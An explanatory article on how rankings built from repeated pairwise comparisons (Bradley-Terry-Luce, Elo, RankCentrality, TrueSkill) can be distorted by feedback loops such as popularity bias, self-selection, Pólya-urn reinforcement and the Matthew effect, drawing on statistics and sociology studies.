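# Feedback loops in rankings built from repeated comparisons: popularity bias, self-selection and the Matthew effect

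## How repeated comparisons become a ranking

A ranking from pairwise comparisons orders competitors by merit, using the results of many contests between two competitors at a time. The competitors can be anything people rank, such as chess players, job applicants, essays or chatbots. People can't observe the competitors' quality directly, so they infer it from who beat whom, usually with results for only a small fraction of the possible pairs. Organisers usually run more than one round, and success in one round can change who takes part in the next, so the ranking can influence the results it is later based on.

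Chess is the oldest case of ranking by repeated comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the standard statistical model back to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, and lists later uses from wine tasting to university rankings. Employers choosing among applicants face the same task. In education research the method is called comparative judgement, and assessors read two pieces of student writing and pick the better one. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) collects 101 data sets of this kind from many fields. In one study it describes, 142 Brazilian legislators chose between pairs of ministries so that researchers could work out which cabinet posts parties value most. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case for AI models, Chatbot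 Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one.

People use marks out of ten differently. One marker's 7 is another's 5, and the same marker may drift over an afternoon. This can make marks less accurate than a verdict of better or worse, even though they look simpler to ask for and seem to carry more information. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested both methods with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to compare pairs or to give numbers, then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which was larger. For the areas of circles, direct comparisons were wrong 6% of the time and converted numbers 17%. For the pitch of piano notes, the error rates were 20% and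 29%. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks, often by nearly half. The gain in accuracy almost vanished for counting spelling mistakes (40% against 42%). For advertising taglines, which have no right answer, workers who compared pairs disagreed slightly more than those who gave numbers.

### The cycle

*Fair Pairs* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2024) divides the process into steps. Sampling selects the competitors for a round, pairing matches them up, and judges compare each pair. The results go into a comparison graph, a network with a point for each competitor and a link between any two that have met. A recovery method uses the graph to calculate a score for each competitor and sorts them by score, and then the next round begins.

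The simulations have 400 competitors, and each round samples 20% of them to form 40 pairs. After 500 rounds, the graph holds 20,000 comparisons, an average of 100 per competitor. But 400 competitors make 79,800 possible pairs, and if the draw is random, more than three quarters of those pairs have still never met. The relative ranking of any two competitors is therefore based mostly on indirect comparisons through other competitors.

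The links record results as proportions. If A has beaten B in three of four meetings, the link from B to A has a weight of 0.75 and the link from A to B has a weight of 0.25. These weights don't show how many times the two have met, so 3 wins out of 4 and 75 out of 100 give the same weights. Some methods instead keep a separate link for every meeting.

Each competitor has a skill score and a perceived score. The skill score is its true strength, which nobody observes and which the people running the ranking want to recover. The perceived score is the strength that judges act on, and Ahnert and colleagues call the difference between the two bias. If an applicant has a skill score of 1.0 but seems 0.4 weaker to interviewers because of a nervous manner, the perceived score is 0.6. Since verdicts depend only on perceived scores, extra comparisons make the estimate of the perceived order more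 precise but don't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

To get from verdicts to scores, one needs a rule that connects them. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, which gives the chance that competitor *i* beats competitor *j* from the gap *d* between their perceived scores, $s_i$ and $s_j$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = s_i - s_j$$

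The probability of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Competitors with equal scores each win 50% of the time. With a lead of 1, the stronger competitor wins with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and with a lead of 2, about 88%. Adding the same number to every score changes no probability, so the zero point is arbitrary, and analysts often fix it by making the scores add up to zero.

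A lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and odds multiply along a chain. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the odds of A over C are 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.4 to 1, even if A and C have never met. This property makes it possible to rank items when many pairs have never been compared. It also nearly defines the model. Hamilton and colleagues recount that the statistician I. J. Good derived the BTL formula in 1955 by requiring odds to multiply in this way. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and the psychologist Duncan Luce reached it in 1959 from an axiom about choice.

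Giving each competitor a single score is a strong assumption, though. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample, because no set of scores can make each of the three options beat the next in a circle. They also point out that 400 competitors have 79,800 separate win probabilities, which the BTL model has to reproduce with 399 free parameters. When real contests contain circles of wins, a competitor's fitted score is a kind of average that depends on which opponents it happened to face.

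### Recovering the order

The crudest method is to count wins. In a round-robin, where everyone meets everyone equally often, this gives the same order as fitting the BTL model. Otherwise, the count favors competitors who are compared more often, so one with 30 wins from 60 comparisons ranks above one with 20 wins from 25.

Dividing wins by comparisons gives the win ratio, which reverses that order (50% against 80%) but still doesn't account for who the opponents were. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, simulated 400 competitors who each met a limited set of opponents, and the win ratio's error persisted however often each pair met. Random pairing reduces the problem because everyone faces opponents of roughly similar average strength. That may be why Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, found raw scores less reliable and valid than model-based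 ones in only about a fifth of the published studies he reanalysed. A refinement called David's Score also adds the wins of the opponents a competitor beat and subtracts the losses of the opponents that beat it. But it uses only a competitor's near neighbours in the graph, so the best member of a weak group can still rank too high.

Maximum likelihood fits the BTL model to the whole graph by finding the scores that make the recorded results most probable. With these scores, each competitor's expected number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number. Twenty wins against strong opponents therefore produce a higher score than twenty against weak ones, and a result between two competitors can shift the scores of others.

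Elo ratings, familiar from chess, need no stored record. After each game the organiser compares the result with the prediction and moves the ratings. ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*, which the Irish Chess Union uses, have the rule in this form:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K \times (A - E)$$

Here *A* is the actual score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), *E* is the expected score and *K* caps the change per game. A favourite with a lead of 1 on the BTL scale gains 0.27*K* by winning and drops 0.73*K* by losing, and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. According to *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024), this is stochastic gradient descent on the BTL likelihood, so each game moves the scores slightly towards values that would have made its result more likely. A larger *K* lets ratings follow changes in form more quickly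 but also makes them fluctuate more. Because the ratings also depend on the order of the games, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a BTL fit whenever the full history is available. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025), which also applies Elo to Chatbot Arena votes, guarantees that in the long run Elo's predicted win rates have no systematic error for players who appear often enough. The guarantee does not cover players who appear rarely.

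RankCentrality, the method of Negahban and colleagues, scores competitors using a random walk on the comparison graph. At each step, the walk may move from the current competitor to a past opponent, with a probability proportional to the share of their meetings that the opponent won. Otherwise it stays put. The walk tends to move from losers towards winners, and a competitor's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. If the graph contains only A and B, and A won three of their four meetings, the walk spends 75% of the time at A and 25% at B. The natural logarithm of this 3-to-1 ratio, about 1.1, is exactly the gap that a BTL fit gives. With more competitors, beating one that the walk visits often brings more visits than beating one it rarely visits. In simulations by Negahban and colleagues, the error was about the same as that of the BTL fit.

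### Why the graph must be connected

If two chess clubs never play each other, adding 5 to every score in one club does not change the probability of any result in the games that took place. We therefore cannot tell from the results whether the best player of one club would beat the worst player of the other. Ranking all the competitors requires a connected graph, in which a path of comparisons joins any two of them. Fang and colleagues give the threshold at which random pairs are likely to form a connected graph. For 400 competitors it is roughly 1,200 pairs, or about 30 rounds of the schedule that Ahnert and colleagues simulated.

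If the two clubs play only one match against each other, a BTL fit will push the winner's whole club upwards without limit, because that club has won every match between them. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the estimates are finite exactly when, however one splits the competitors into two groups, somebody in each group has beaten somebody in the other. A single competitor who always wins or always loses violates this condition. Before ranking the drivers of the 2002 NASCAR season, Negahban and colleagues dropped four who had finished last in every race they entered. A common alternative is to add a mild penalty on extreme scores, which keeps every estimate finite.

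The comparison graph must be connected, but some connected graphs are much better than others. Shah and colleagues compared graphs of different shapes with the same number of comparisons. A graph in which every pair meets does as well as any, and so, surprisingly, does a star, in which everybody meets one central competitor. A barbell (two tight clusters with a single link between them) does far worse, because all the information about how the clusters compare comes from one pair. A path, where each competitor meets only its neighbours in a line, also does far worse. When the same team tested several shapes with paid workers, the path was again the worst.

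### How precision grows

Judges are inconsistent and strong competitors sometimes lose, so a handful of results can mislead. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance. Suppose two competitors meet *n* times and the stronger has a chance *p* of winning each time. The observed share of wins varies by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. To convert a small change in that share into a change in the score gap, one divides by $p(1-p)$, which gives

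$$\text{standard error of the gap} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

For evenly matched competitors, *p* is one half and the standard error simplifies to $2/\sqrt{n}$. This is about 0.4 after 25 comparisons and 0.2 after 100, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. With a true gap of 0.4, the stronger competitor wins 60% of the time, yet after 25 comparisons that gap is only about one standard error.

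| True lead | Chance of winning | Error after 25 comparisons | Error after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.94 | 0.47 |

Lopsided matches measure the gap less precisely, since the result is nearly certain beforehand. Indirect evidence is also less precise. If A, B and C are equal, A and C have each met B 25 times, and no other chain of matches connects A to C, then the gaps A to B and B to C each have an error of 0.4. Together these give an error of about 0.57 for the gap between A and C.

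The number of comparisons needed depends on how far apart the competitors are. Kinnear and colleagues conclude that ten per item are generally sufficient, while earlier guidelines ranged from 10 to 41. Scores in comparative-judgement studies typically have a standard deviation between 1.5 and 3.5, so an error of about half a point makes neighbouring items hard to separate but preserves the broad order. The same error would be too large for ranking closely matched competitors at the top of a field.

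Errors also vary between competitors in the same ranking. In the NASCAR data, plain RankCentrality ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second of 83 drivers, based on one race each in a 36-race season. As Fang and colleagues point out, the usual theory of these errors assumes that who meets whom is independent of the competitors' strength, and that assumption fails once winning affects who is sampled.

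## How success leads to more comparisons

In a knockout tournament with 16 players, eight of them play one match and the champion plays four, because only winners continue. Repeated rankings often follow a milder version of this rule. A competitor's rank after one round affects its chance of taking part in the next, and the results of that next round change its rank, which creates a feedback loop.

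### The loop as a formula

Let $x_i(t)$ be the position of competitor *i* after round *t*, measured from 0 for last place to 1 for first, and let $\theta_i$ be its skill score. A straight line is the simplest way to write the link from rank to sampling:

$$P(i \text{ takes part in round } t+1) = \alpha + \beta\,x_i(t) + \gamma\,\theta_i$$

The slope $\beta$, the loop strength, is how much a competitor's chance of taking part rises when it moves from last place to first with its skill unchanged. The term $\gamma\theta_i$ covers reasons for taking part that depend on skill and would exist without any ranking, such as a coach's recommendation. Strong competitors tend to rank high, so anyone who compares participation rates by rank without accounting for skill will mistake some of the effect of $\gamma$ for $\beta$.

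The recovery method supplies the other link, because it turns all the results so far into new positions:

$$x_i(t+1) = R_i(\text{results of rounds } 1 \text{ to } t+1)$$

The loop needs both links. If the organiser samples at random and everyone accepts the comparisons they are offered, $\beta$ is zero and the ranking does not influence the comparisons it is built from.

If $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0$, the last-placed competitor has a 10% chance of taking part in each round and the first-placed competitor has a 30% chance. Over 500 rounds, a competitor that stays at the top collects about 150 comparisons, and one that stays at the bottom collects about 50.

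The chance of being compared can also rise exponentially with rank instead of linearly, as in the rank-based sampling that Ahnert and colleagues simulate, where the lowest ranks keep a small minimum chance, or sampling floor. Loop strength then varies along the ranking. If the chance grows in proportion to $e^{3x}$, for example, the slope at the top is about 20 times the slope at the bottom, so moving up a place near the top brings many more extra comparisons than moving up a place near the bottom.

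Loop strength can be negative too, as when a teacher gives the weakest pupils extra matches. Systems theorists call a loop positive if it amplifies a difference and negative if it dampens one. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) warn that other fields use "positive" for welcome loops and "negative" for unwelcome ones. They add that a positive loop does not have to grow without limit, because something in the system may saturate. In a ranking, for instance, the chance of taking part cannot exceed 100%.

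### Three routes

Popularity bias starts when the organiser selects the leaders for comparison more often. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens in recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. A system that cannot observe quality may order items by how often people have chosen them. People pick more readily from the top of a list, so a high position brings an item more choices, which help it stay there or move higher. This can happen even if no user cares about popularity, and worse items can end up above better ones.

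With self-selection, competitors decide whether to compete. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that successful people may be more eager to compete again, and they count this as a form of the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's name for advantage that comes from past success. Others never enter. For example, students whose parents did not go to college may think themselves unworthy of applying for a scholarship. Success can also make another comparison less likely. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, who built a rating system for Microsoft's online gaming service, Xbox Live, report in *TrueSkill* that some players stopped playing to protect their rating.

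Winning can also bring resources that raise real skill. In an example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, people who make videos or other content earn more and get more practice when they have a large audience, so their next work is better. This may benefit the audience if quality rises steeply with popularity, or harm it if small producers give up. In the formula, this effect changes $\theta_i$ itself, so it can occur even when $\beta$ is zero.

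All three routes produce a ranking in which early winners stay ahead, but they predict different things when the organiser changes the rules:

| Route | Skill of early winners | If invitations are random but competitors may refuse | If everyone must take part equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity bias | Unchanged | Extra comparisons disappear | Extra comparisons disappear |
| Self-selection | Unchanged | Extra comparisons remain | Extra comparisons disappear |
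| Resources | Rises | Early winners beat the same opponents more often | Early winners beat the same opponents more often |

Early winners whose skill has not improved should do slightly worse later against the same opponents, because some of them won by luck. A rising share of wins therefore suggests an effect of resources, provided the judges do not know the ranking. Tennenholtz and colleagues give two reasons why people who know the ranking may favour the popular item. They may be unable to see quality in advance and use popularity as a clue to it, or they may enjoy a film more when their friends have seen it too. In both cases, the perceived score can rise without any change in skill.

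Pagan and colleagues sort feedback loops in automated decisions by what the decision changes, and found five kinds in 24 papers. A decision can change who is in the pool (a sampling loop), the people themselves (an individual loop), their measured features (a feature loop), the outcome (an outcome loop) or the data used for the next prediction (a machine-learning model loop). Popularity bias and self-selection are sampling loops because rank changes who takes part, while growth in skill through resources is an individual loop.

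One example of a sampling loop is college admissions, where a group with low admission rates may apply less the next year. Another is a voice assistant that works badly for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using it, the company gets even less of their speech to learn from, so the loop also affects the data behind the next prediction. In rankings built from comparisons, a loop that changes who takes part is hard to separate from one that changes the data, because the organiser gets results only for the competitors who take part.

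Pagan and colleagues simulated a sampling loop on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size. Users who received no recommendation left, and the chance that a replacement came from a given group equaled that group's current share of users. The group with less interest in the recommended item shrank from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed near that size. The difference in interest started the decline, and the recruitment rule made it larger.

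They call a loop adversarial when people react strategically to the decisions about them. None of the sampling loops in their 24 papers is adversarial, but the Xbox players who stopped playing to protect their ratings seem to be a clear case.

### The Pólya urn

A lasting gap can form without any difference in skill or interest. The standard demonstration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), the mathematician George Pólya introduced this model partly to study the spread of infectious disease. Here the two colours can stand for two equally good items, and the balls for the times people have chosen them.

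The share of red balls settles down in every run, but at a different value each time. After two draws, the chance that both were red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both were black is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The pattern continues. Any particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* reds has the probability

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

and there are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences. Multiplying the two gives $1/(n+1)$, whatever *k* is. All numbers of red draws from 0 to *n* are therefore equally likely, and in the long run the share of red is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. In half of all runs, one colour ends with more than three quarters of the balls. In a fifth of them, one colour ends with more than 90%.

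The early draws affect the final share most. The first one moves the leader's share from 50% to 67%, but once the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw moves it by less than one percentage point. Starting with more balls weakens the effect of early draws. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the final share has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, against 29 when it starts with one of each. An organiser can similarly reduce the effect of early results by collecting results from everybody before letting the ranking influence anything.

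The formula for a sequence depends on how many reds came up, not on their order. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, the draws therefore look exactly as if red had a fixed probability from the start, chosen at random between 0 and 1, and the draws were independent. If an item ends with 80% of all choices, it may be an ordinary item that had a lucky start, or people may have preferred it four to one from the beginning, and no one can tell which from the record of that one run. Finding out would require several separate runs with the same items, or an experiment that changes the popularity of some of them.

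Small changes to the rule alter the outcome. In Bernard Friedman's version, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour, and the share always returns to one half. This holds even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, which Pemantle says many people find odd.

*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews a family of urns that explains both results. In these urns, the chance that the next ball is red can be any function of the current share of red. The share tends to rise where that chance is higher than the share and fall where it is lower. For two equal items, a small lead tends to shrink if the function's slope at the 50% point is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The Pólya urn has a slope of exactly 1 everywhere, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall, and the effect of early luck persists.

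Franchini gives an example in which each new customer asks three earlier customers which of two products they bought. With probability *p* the customer buys the majority's choice, and otherwise buys the other product. If the next customer's chance of buying a product is plotted against that product's market share, the slope at the 50% point is 1.5 × (2*p* − 1), which passes 1 when *p* is 5/6. If customers follow the majority 80% of the time, the market returns to an even split. If they do so 90% of the time, one product ends with about 85% of the market and the other with 15%, and which one leads is random.

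The slope also affects how quickly a lead disappears. In Friedman's urn, if each draw adds three balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, the slope is 1/2 and the expected imbalance halves every time the number of draws quadruples. If each draw instead adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, the slope is 999/1001. By Franchini's formula for such urns, halving the imbalance would then take about $10^{150}$ times as many draws. The share of each colour is still proven to return to one half as the number of draws goes to infinity, but nobody running a ranking would see this happen.

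### When only the order counts

In the Pólya urn, a bigger lead brings a bigger advantage. In many rankings, however, the competitor in first place gets the same advantage whether it leads by one vote or by a million. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2023), in *Ranking-Based Rich-Get-Richer Processes*, work out what happens when growth depends on rank alone. In one of their examples, item *i* has a basic appeal $a_i$ and receives a bonus $\lambda_{r(i)}$ that depends on its rank $r(i)$, with larger bonuses for higher ranks. Its chance of receiving the next ball is

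$$q_i = \frac{a_i + \lambda_{r(i)}}{\sum_j \left(a_j + \lambda_{r(j)}\right)}$$

If two items each have an appeal of 1 and the current leader gets a bonus of 1, the leader receives each new ball with probability 2/3, so its share of the balls settles at 2/3. Either item can end up as the leader, so a given item's share settles at either 1/3 or 2/3, whereas in a Pólya urn it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

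They prove that the order eventually stops changing if, in every pair, at least one item grows faster on average whenever it is ahead. In the example, an item that has just taken the lead has a 50% chance of never being caught, so the chance that the two items return to a tie ten times is about one in a thousand. The order is usually settled after a handful of draws. The general proof works the same way. Each time the item that benefits from leading gets ahead, it has at least some fixed chance of staying ahead for good, so it cannot keep losing the lead forever.

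Analytis and colleagues show that a ranking can be final only if, while it holds, the items grow at rates in that same order. Suppose the better item has an appeal of 1.5, the worse item has an appeal of 1, and whichever leads gets a bonus of 1. The better item receives 2.5/3.5, or 71%, of new balls when it leads, and the worse item receives 2/3.5, or 57%, when it leads, so either can stay ahead. If the better item's appeal were 2.5, the worse item would receive only 44% of new balls while in front and would eventually lose the lead. With this formula, the worse item can keep first place only when the difference in bonus is larger than the difference in appeal.

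For equal items, reinforcement by rank is harsher than reinforcement by share. An urn of the kind Franchini reviews returns to an even split when the slope is below 1, so weak reinforcement by share has no lasting effect. A bonus for rank makes an item's chance of gaining the next ball jump at the 50% point, and any jump fixes the order. With a bonus of only 0.02, the leader ends with just 50.5% of the balls but stays first permanently. Giving every item a minimum chance doesn't prevent this. Analytis and colleagues prove that as long as every item always has some chance of growing, each self-reproducing order can be the final one from any starting point.

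Ranking links by number of clicks can keep a worse link above a better one. Reddit similarly used to sort comments by upvotes, and Amazon offers sorting by number of reviews. In one model, people click a link if they look at its position and then find it relevant, so the chance of a click is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose 60% of visitors look at the top link and 40% at the second. If 50% of people find the top link relevant, 30% of visitors click it. If 70% would find the second link relevant, only 28% click it, so the better link stays second.

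A ranking by number of wins works the same way, with the chance of taking part replacing the chance of being seen and the chance of winning replacing relevance. A competitor that takes part in 30% of rounds and wins 40% of its comparisons gets 12 wins per 100 rounds, while one that takes part in only 10% of rounds but wins 60% of its comparisons gets 6.

### What an extra comparison is worth

The urns have no equivalent of a defeat, since every draw adds a ball. A competitor that takes part in a comparison may lose, so whether extra comparisons lift it in the ranking depends on how the recovery method treats losses. Consider competitors A and B, who are equally skilled. A has had 100 comparisons and B has had 25, always against opponents of their own strength, and each has won half of them. (Half of 25 is 12.5, which makes sense only as an average.)

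| Scoring rule | A, 100 comparisons | B, 25 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wins | 50 | 12.5 |
| Win ratio, with standard error | 50% ± 5 | 50% ± 10 |
| BTL score relative to opponents, with standard error | 0 ± 0.2 | 0 ± 0.4 |
| BTL score minus three standard errors | −0.6 | −1.2 |

If the ranking counts wins, B could win all 25 of its comparisons and still trail by 25. This completes the feedback loop, because more comparisons bring more wins, which bring a higher rank and then more comparisons. Counting wins can work well in general. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) proves that it identifies the best *k* competitors about as well as any method can, up to a constant factor, without assuming the BTL model or any other pattern in the win probabilities. But being robust to different win probabilities doesn't help when some competitors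 have had four times as many chances to win.

Under the win ratio or a BTL fit, A and B have the same expected score, and A's 75 additional comparisons only make its score more certain. Extra comparisons alone do not raise a competitor's expected score, so the loop does not reinforce itself as it does with a count of wins. It can still distort the ranking, because a competitor that loses its first few comparisons by chance and then drops out of the sample keeps a score that is too low.

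Extra games also bring no expected gain in Elo once a player's rating is right, because rating gains and losses then balance on average. Until that point, extra games tend to move the rating towards the player's true level, which helps underrated players and hurts overrated ones. For example, a player rated 0 on the BTL scale with a true score of 1 expects to gain 0.23*K* in the first game against an opponent at 0.

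Some methods implicitly give points for certainty. For example, a BTL fit with a penalty on extreme scores pulls every competitor towards the middle, and it pulls harder when there are few results, so more comparisons tend to raise the estimates of strong competitors and lower those of weak ones. If a competitor has a true score of 1, its opponents are all at 0 and its results are exactly as expected, then with a common penalty (a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1) its estimate is 0.84 after 25 comparisons and 0.95 after 100. The estimate for a competitor with a true score of −1 falls from −0.84 to −0.95.

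David's Score has a similar property because it adds up results over opponents instead of averaging them. Leaving aside its adjustment for the opponents' own records, a competitor that wins 60% of its meetings gets +4 from 20 opponents and +1 from five, while one that wins 40% gets −4 and −1. Ahnert and colleagues found a comparable effect with RankCentrality when they sampled three times as many members of a disadvantaged group as of the other group. This moved the oversampled group to both extremes of the ranking, which for a time made the group look better represented at the top. The effect faded as comparisons accumulated, so the researchers advise against relying on it to correct a bias.

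TrueSkill stores an average skill and an uncertainty for each player, and its leaderboard shows the average minus three times the uncertainty. Herbrich and colleagues chose this rule so that only players who are both highly skilled and well measured appear at the top. A new player has an average of 25 and an uncertainty of 25/3, so the displayed score starts at 0. Playing more games usually reduces the uncertainty, which raises the displayed score even if the average does not change.

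In an example from Microsoft Research, eight new players meet in one match. The fifth-place player's average skill falls from 25 to 23.7, but the uncertainty falls from 8.3 to 4.9, so the displayed score rises from 0 to about 9. The seventh-place player loses more than seven points of average skill, but their displayed score still rises to about 2.4. Only the last-place player's displayed score falls.

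## The Matthew effect and self-selection

The urn models start from the assumption that success attracts more success. Sociologists have tested this assumption, mostly in science, where committees and readers award grants, prizes and citations partly based on earlier ones. They have also tried to find out whether the advantage arises because judges favor past winners or because winners enter the next competition while losers stay away.

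### Merton's observation

Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists too little. Merton named this pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". He later became an example of it himself when he acknowledged in 1973 that he had relied on Zuckerman's interviews so heavily that she should have been his co-author.

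Merton found the pattern mainly in two situations. When scientists of unequal reputation publish a paper together, readers remember the more famous name. When two scientists make the same discovery independently, the better-known one usually gets the credit. The contributions are equal or nearly equal in both situations, so differences in the work can't explain the difference in credit. Merton also trusted the laureates' accounts because they were admitting to an unfair benefit, whereas victims might have exaggerated. Still, these accounts were recollections, and he didn't count how often credit went to the wrong person.

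Merton thought the habit could also help science. Surveys had found that a typical chemist read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and that psychologists chose 15% to 23% of what they read based on who wrote it. A good idea therefore gets noticed sooner under a famous name, even if a junior colleague loses credit for it. The habit harms science when scientists judge work by the name instead of by reading it. A British committee once rejected a manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning that he had written it.

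Twenty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton described cumulative advantage over whole careers. The process begins when someone meets or exceeds an institution's standard, "whether this be a matter of ability or of chance", and then receives better opportunities, which lead to further success. He did not expect the gaps to grow forever. For example, talented newcomers may avoid a department full of famous elders, and a government may spread its money more widely.

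People's own decisions are part of this process. Children whom a school judges ordinary for their age may come to believe it and stop trying, and poor children are more likely to leave school before anyone notices a late talent. Merton and Zuckerman also held that scientists as a group publish less with age largely because some stop altogether while the rest carry on. Those who stop are hard to study. In one sample of university physicists, five of the 30 who had published little early in their careers became highly productive, but the sample could not include slow starters who had already left university physics.

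### Three causes that look alike

A scientist who wins a prize at 30 and another at 50 may have been better than her rivals all along. The first prize may have paid for equipment and training that made her better. Or the first prize may have impressed the second committee. Only the last is a Matthew effect in the strict sense, because the advantage comes from the success itself and not from skill.

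Lasting differences in skill are enough to make past winners more likely than past losers to win again. Suppose half the applicants have a 40% chance of winning any competition they enter, the other half have a 10% chance, and winning doesn't change these chances. Of those who win the first competition, 80% belong to the stronger half, so past winners win the second one 34% of the time. Only 40% of the losers belong to the stronger half, so they win the second competition 22% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the results could mistake this gap of 12 percentage points for a Matthew effect.

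Comparing near-identical contributions can mislead too. The biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two joint papers side by side in one journal issue and took turns as first author. The paper with Lewontin's name first received about 525 citations and the other about 310. They attributed the difference to the Matthew effect, since Lewontin was better known to the readers. But the paper with Hubby's name first described a method and the other applied it to natural populations, and perhaps more people needed the results than the method.

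A researcher can rule out lasting differences in skill by giving early success to people at random. Those who receive it and those who don't then start out equally skilled on average, so any later gap must come from the success. To tell whether the success improved the winners' skill or only brought them recognition, the researcher can, for example, ask judges who don't know about the earlier win to assess their later work.

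### Handing out success at random

Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil did this in 2014 on four working websites with their own users, rather than in an artificial music market like the one other sociologists built in 2006. Healy (2014) describes the set-ups in *success breeds success up to a point*.

| Website | Recipients, selected at random from | Gift | Later success without the gift | With the gift |
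|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects with no funding | A small part of the funding goal | 39% attracted a donor | 70% |
| Epinions (reviews) | 305 new reviews that the team thought very helpful | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 |
| Wikipedia | 521 editors from the most productive 1% | An award | Fewer awards from other editors | More |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 recent petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 |

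The results count only what other people did after the gift. A rating does not improve a finished review, so recognition is the natural explanation for the gap on Epinions. The Wikipedia result is harder to interpret, because an award may encourage an editor to work more, and the extra work could earn the next award. The difference on Change.org could easily be due to chance.

The team also tested whether larger gifts bring larger returns. They gave some Kickstarter projects nothing, some a donation of 1% of the goal from one donor, and some four such donations from four donors. Other donors then gave to 32%, 74% and 87% of these projects, respectively. The first donation added 42 percentage points and the next three together added 13, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Stony Brook University announced in *study shows success breeds success* that larger amounts of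 early success had "failed to produce greater subsequent success". This is a little too strong, since a difference can be real without being significant, and a share that is already 74% has little room to rise. The figures still support the team's conclusion that returns diminish, and that cumulative advantage may not produce extreme inequality unless people also differ in quality or start from unequal positions.

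The weak result for petitions led to a larger trial. For *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) wrote 400 petitions about economic inequality in the United States, varying the state, the proposed tax and the argument. Each began with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported all the petitions. Some visitors signed many petitions, and one signed 321. When the researchers excluded everyone who had signed more than one, the average number of new signatures rose with the starting number, from 0.47 to 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81.

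So the effect exists, but it took about 150 initial signatures to bring in one more. The design isolated one mechanism, people's greater willingness to sign when they see that others have. The initial signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular ones, and the volunteers did not pass the petitions on to friends. On a site where early support also brings a better position on the page, the total effect could be much larger.

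### Deciding whether to take part

The recipients in these experiments had already entered. In most competitions people first decide whether to enter, and this self-selection distorts a ranking when their reasons are related to their results.

In an example from Ahnert and colleagues, some students do not apply for a scholarship because they think themselves unworthy. These students are missing from the comparison graph, so no recovery method can rank them correctly. Suppose two groups of 200 students are equally able, but everyone in the first group applies and half of the second does not, for reasons unrelated to ability. If the committee gives 30 scholarships to the best applicants, about 20 go to the first group and 10 to the second, instead of 15 each. About 10% of applicants from each group succeed, so a committee that checks its success rates for fairness will not detect the disparity.

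Others give up after a loss. Gregor Mendel was so disappointed by the response to his papers on heredity, Merton recounts, that he refused to publish his later results. If every competitor behaved like this, rankings would consist mostly of luck. Imagine that all competitors are equally good, each match is a coin toss and everyone retires after their first defeat. Half of them finish with no wins from one match, a quarter with one win from two and an eighth with two wins from three. Their average win ratio is

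$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{2^n} = 1-\ln 2 \approx 0.31$$

although each of them had an even chance in every match. The few who happened to win several times in a row look far better than the rest, and nobody who lost early returns to correct the record.

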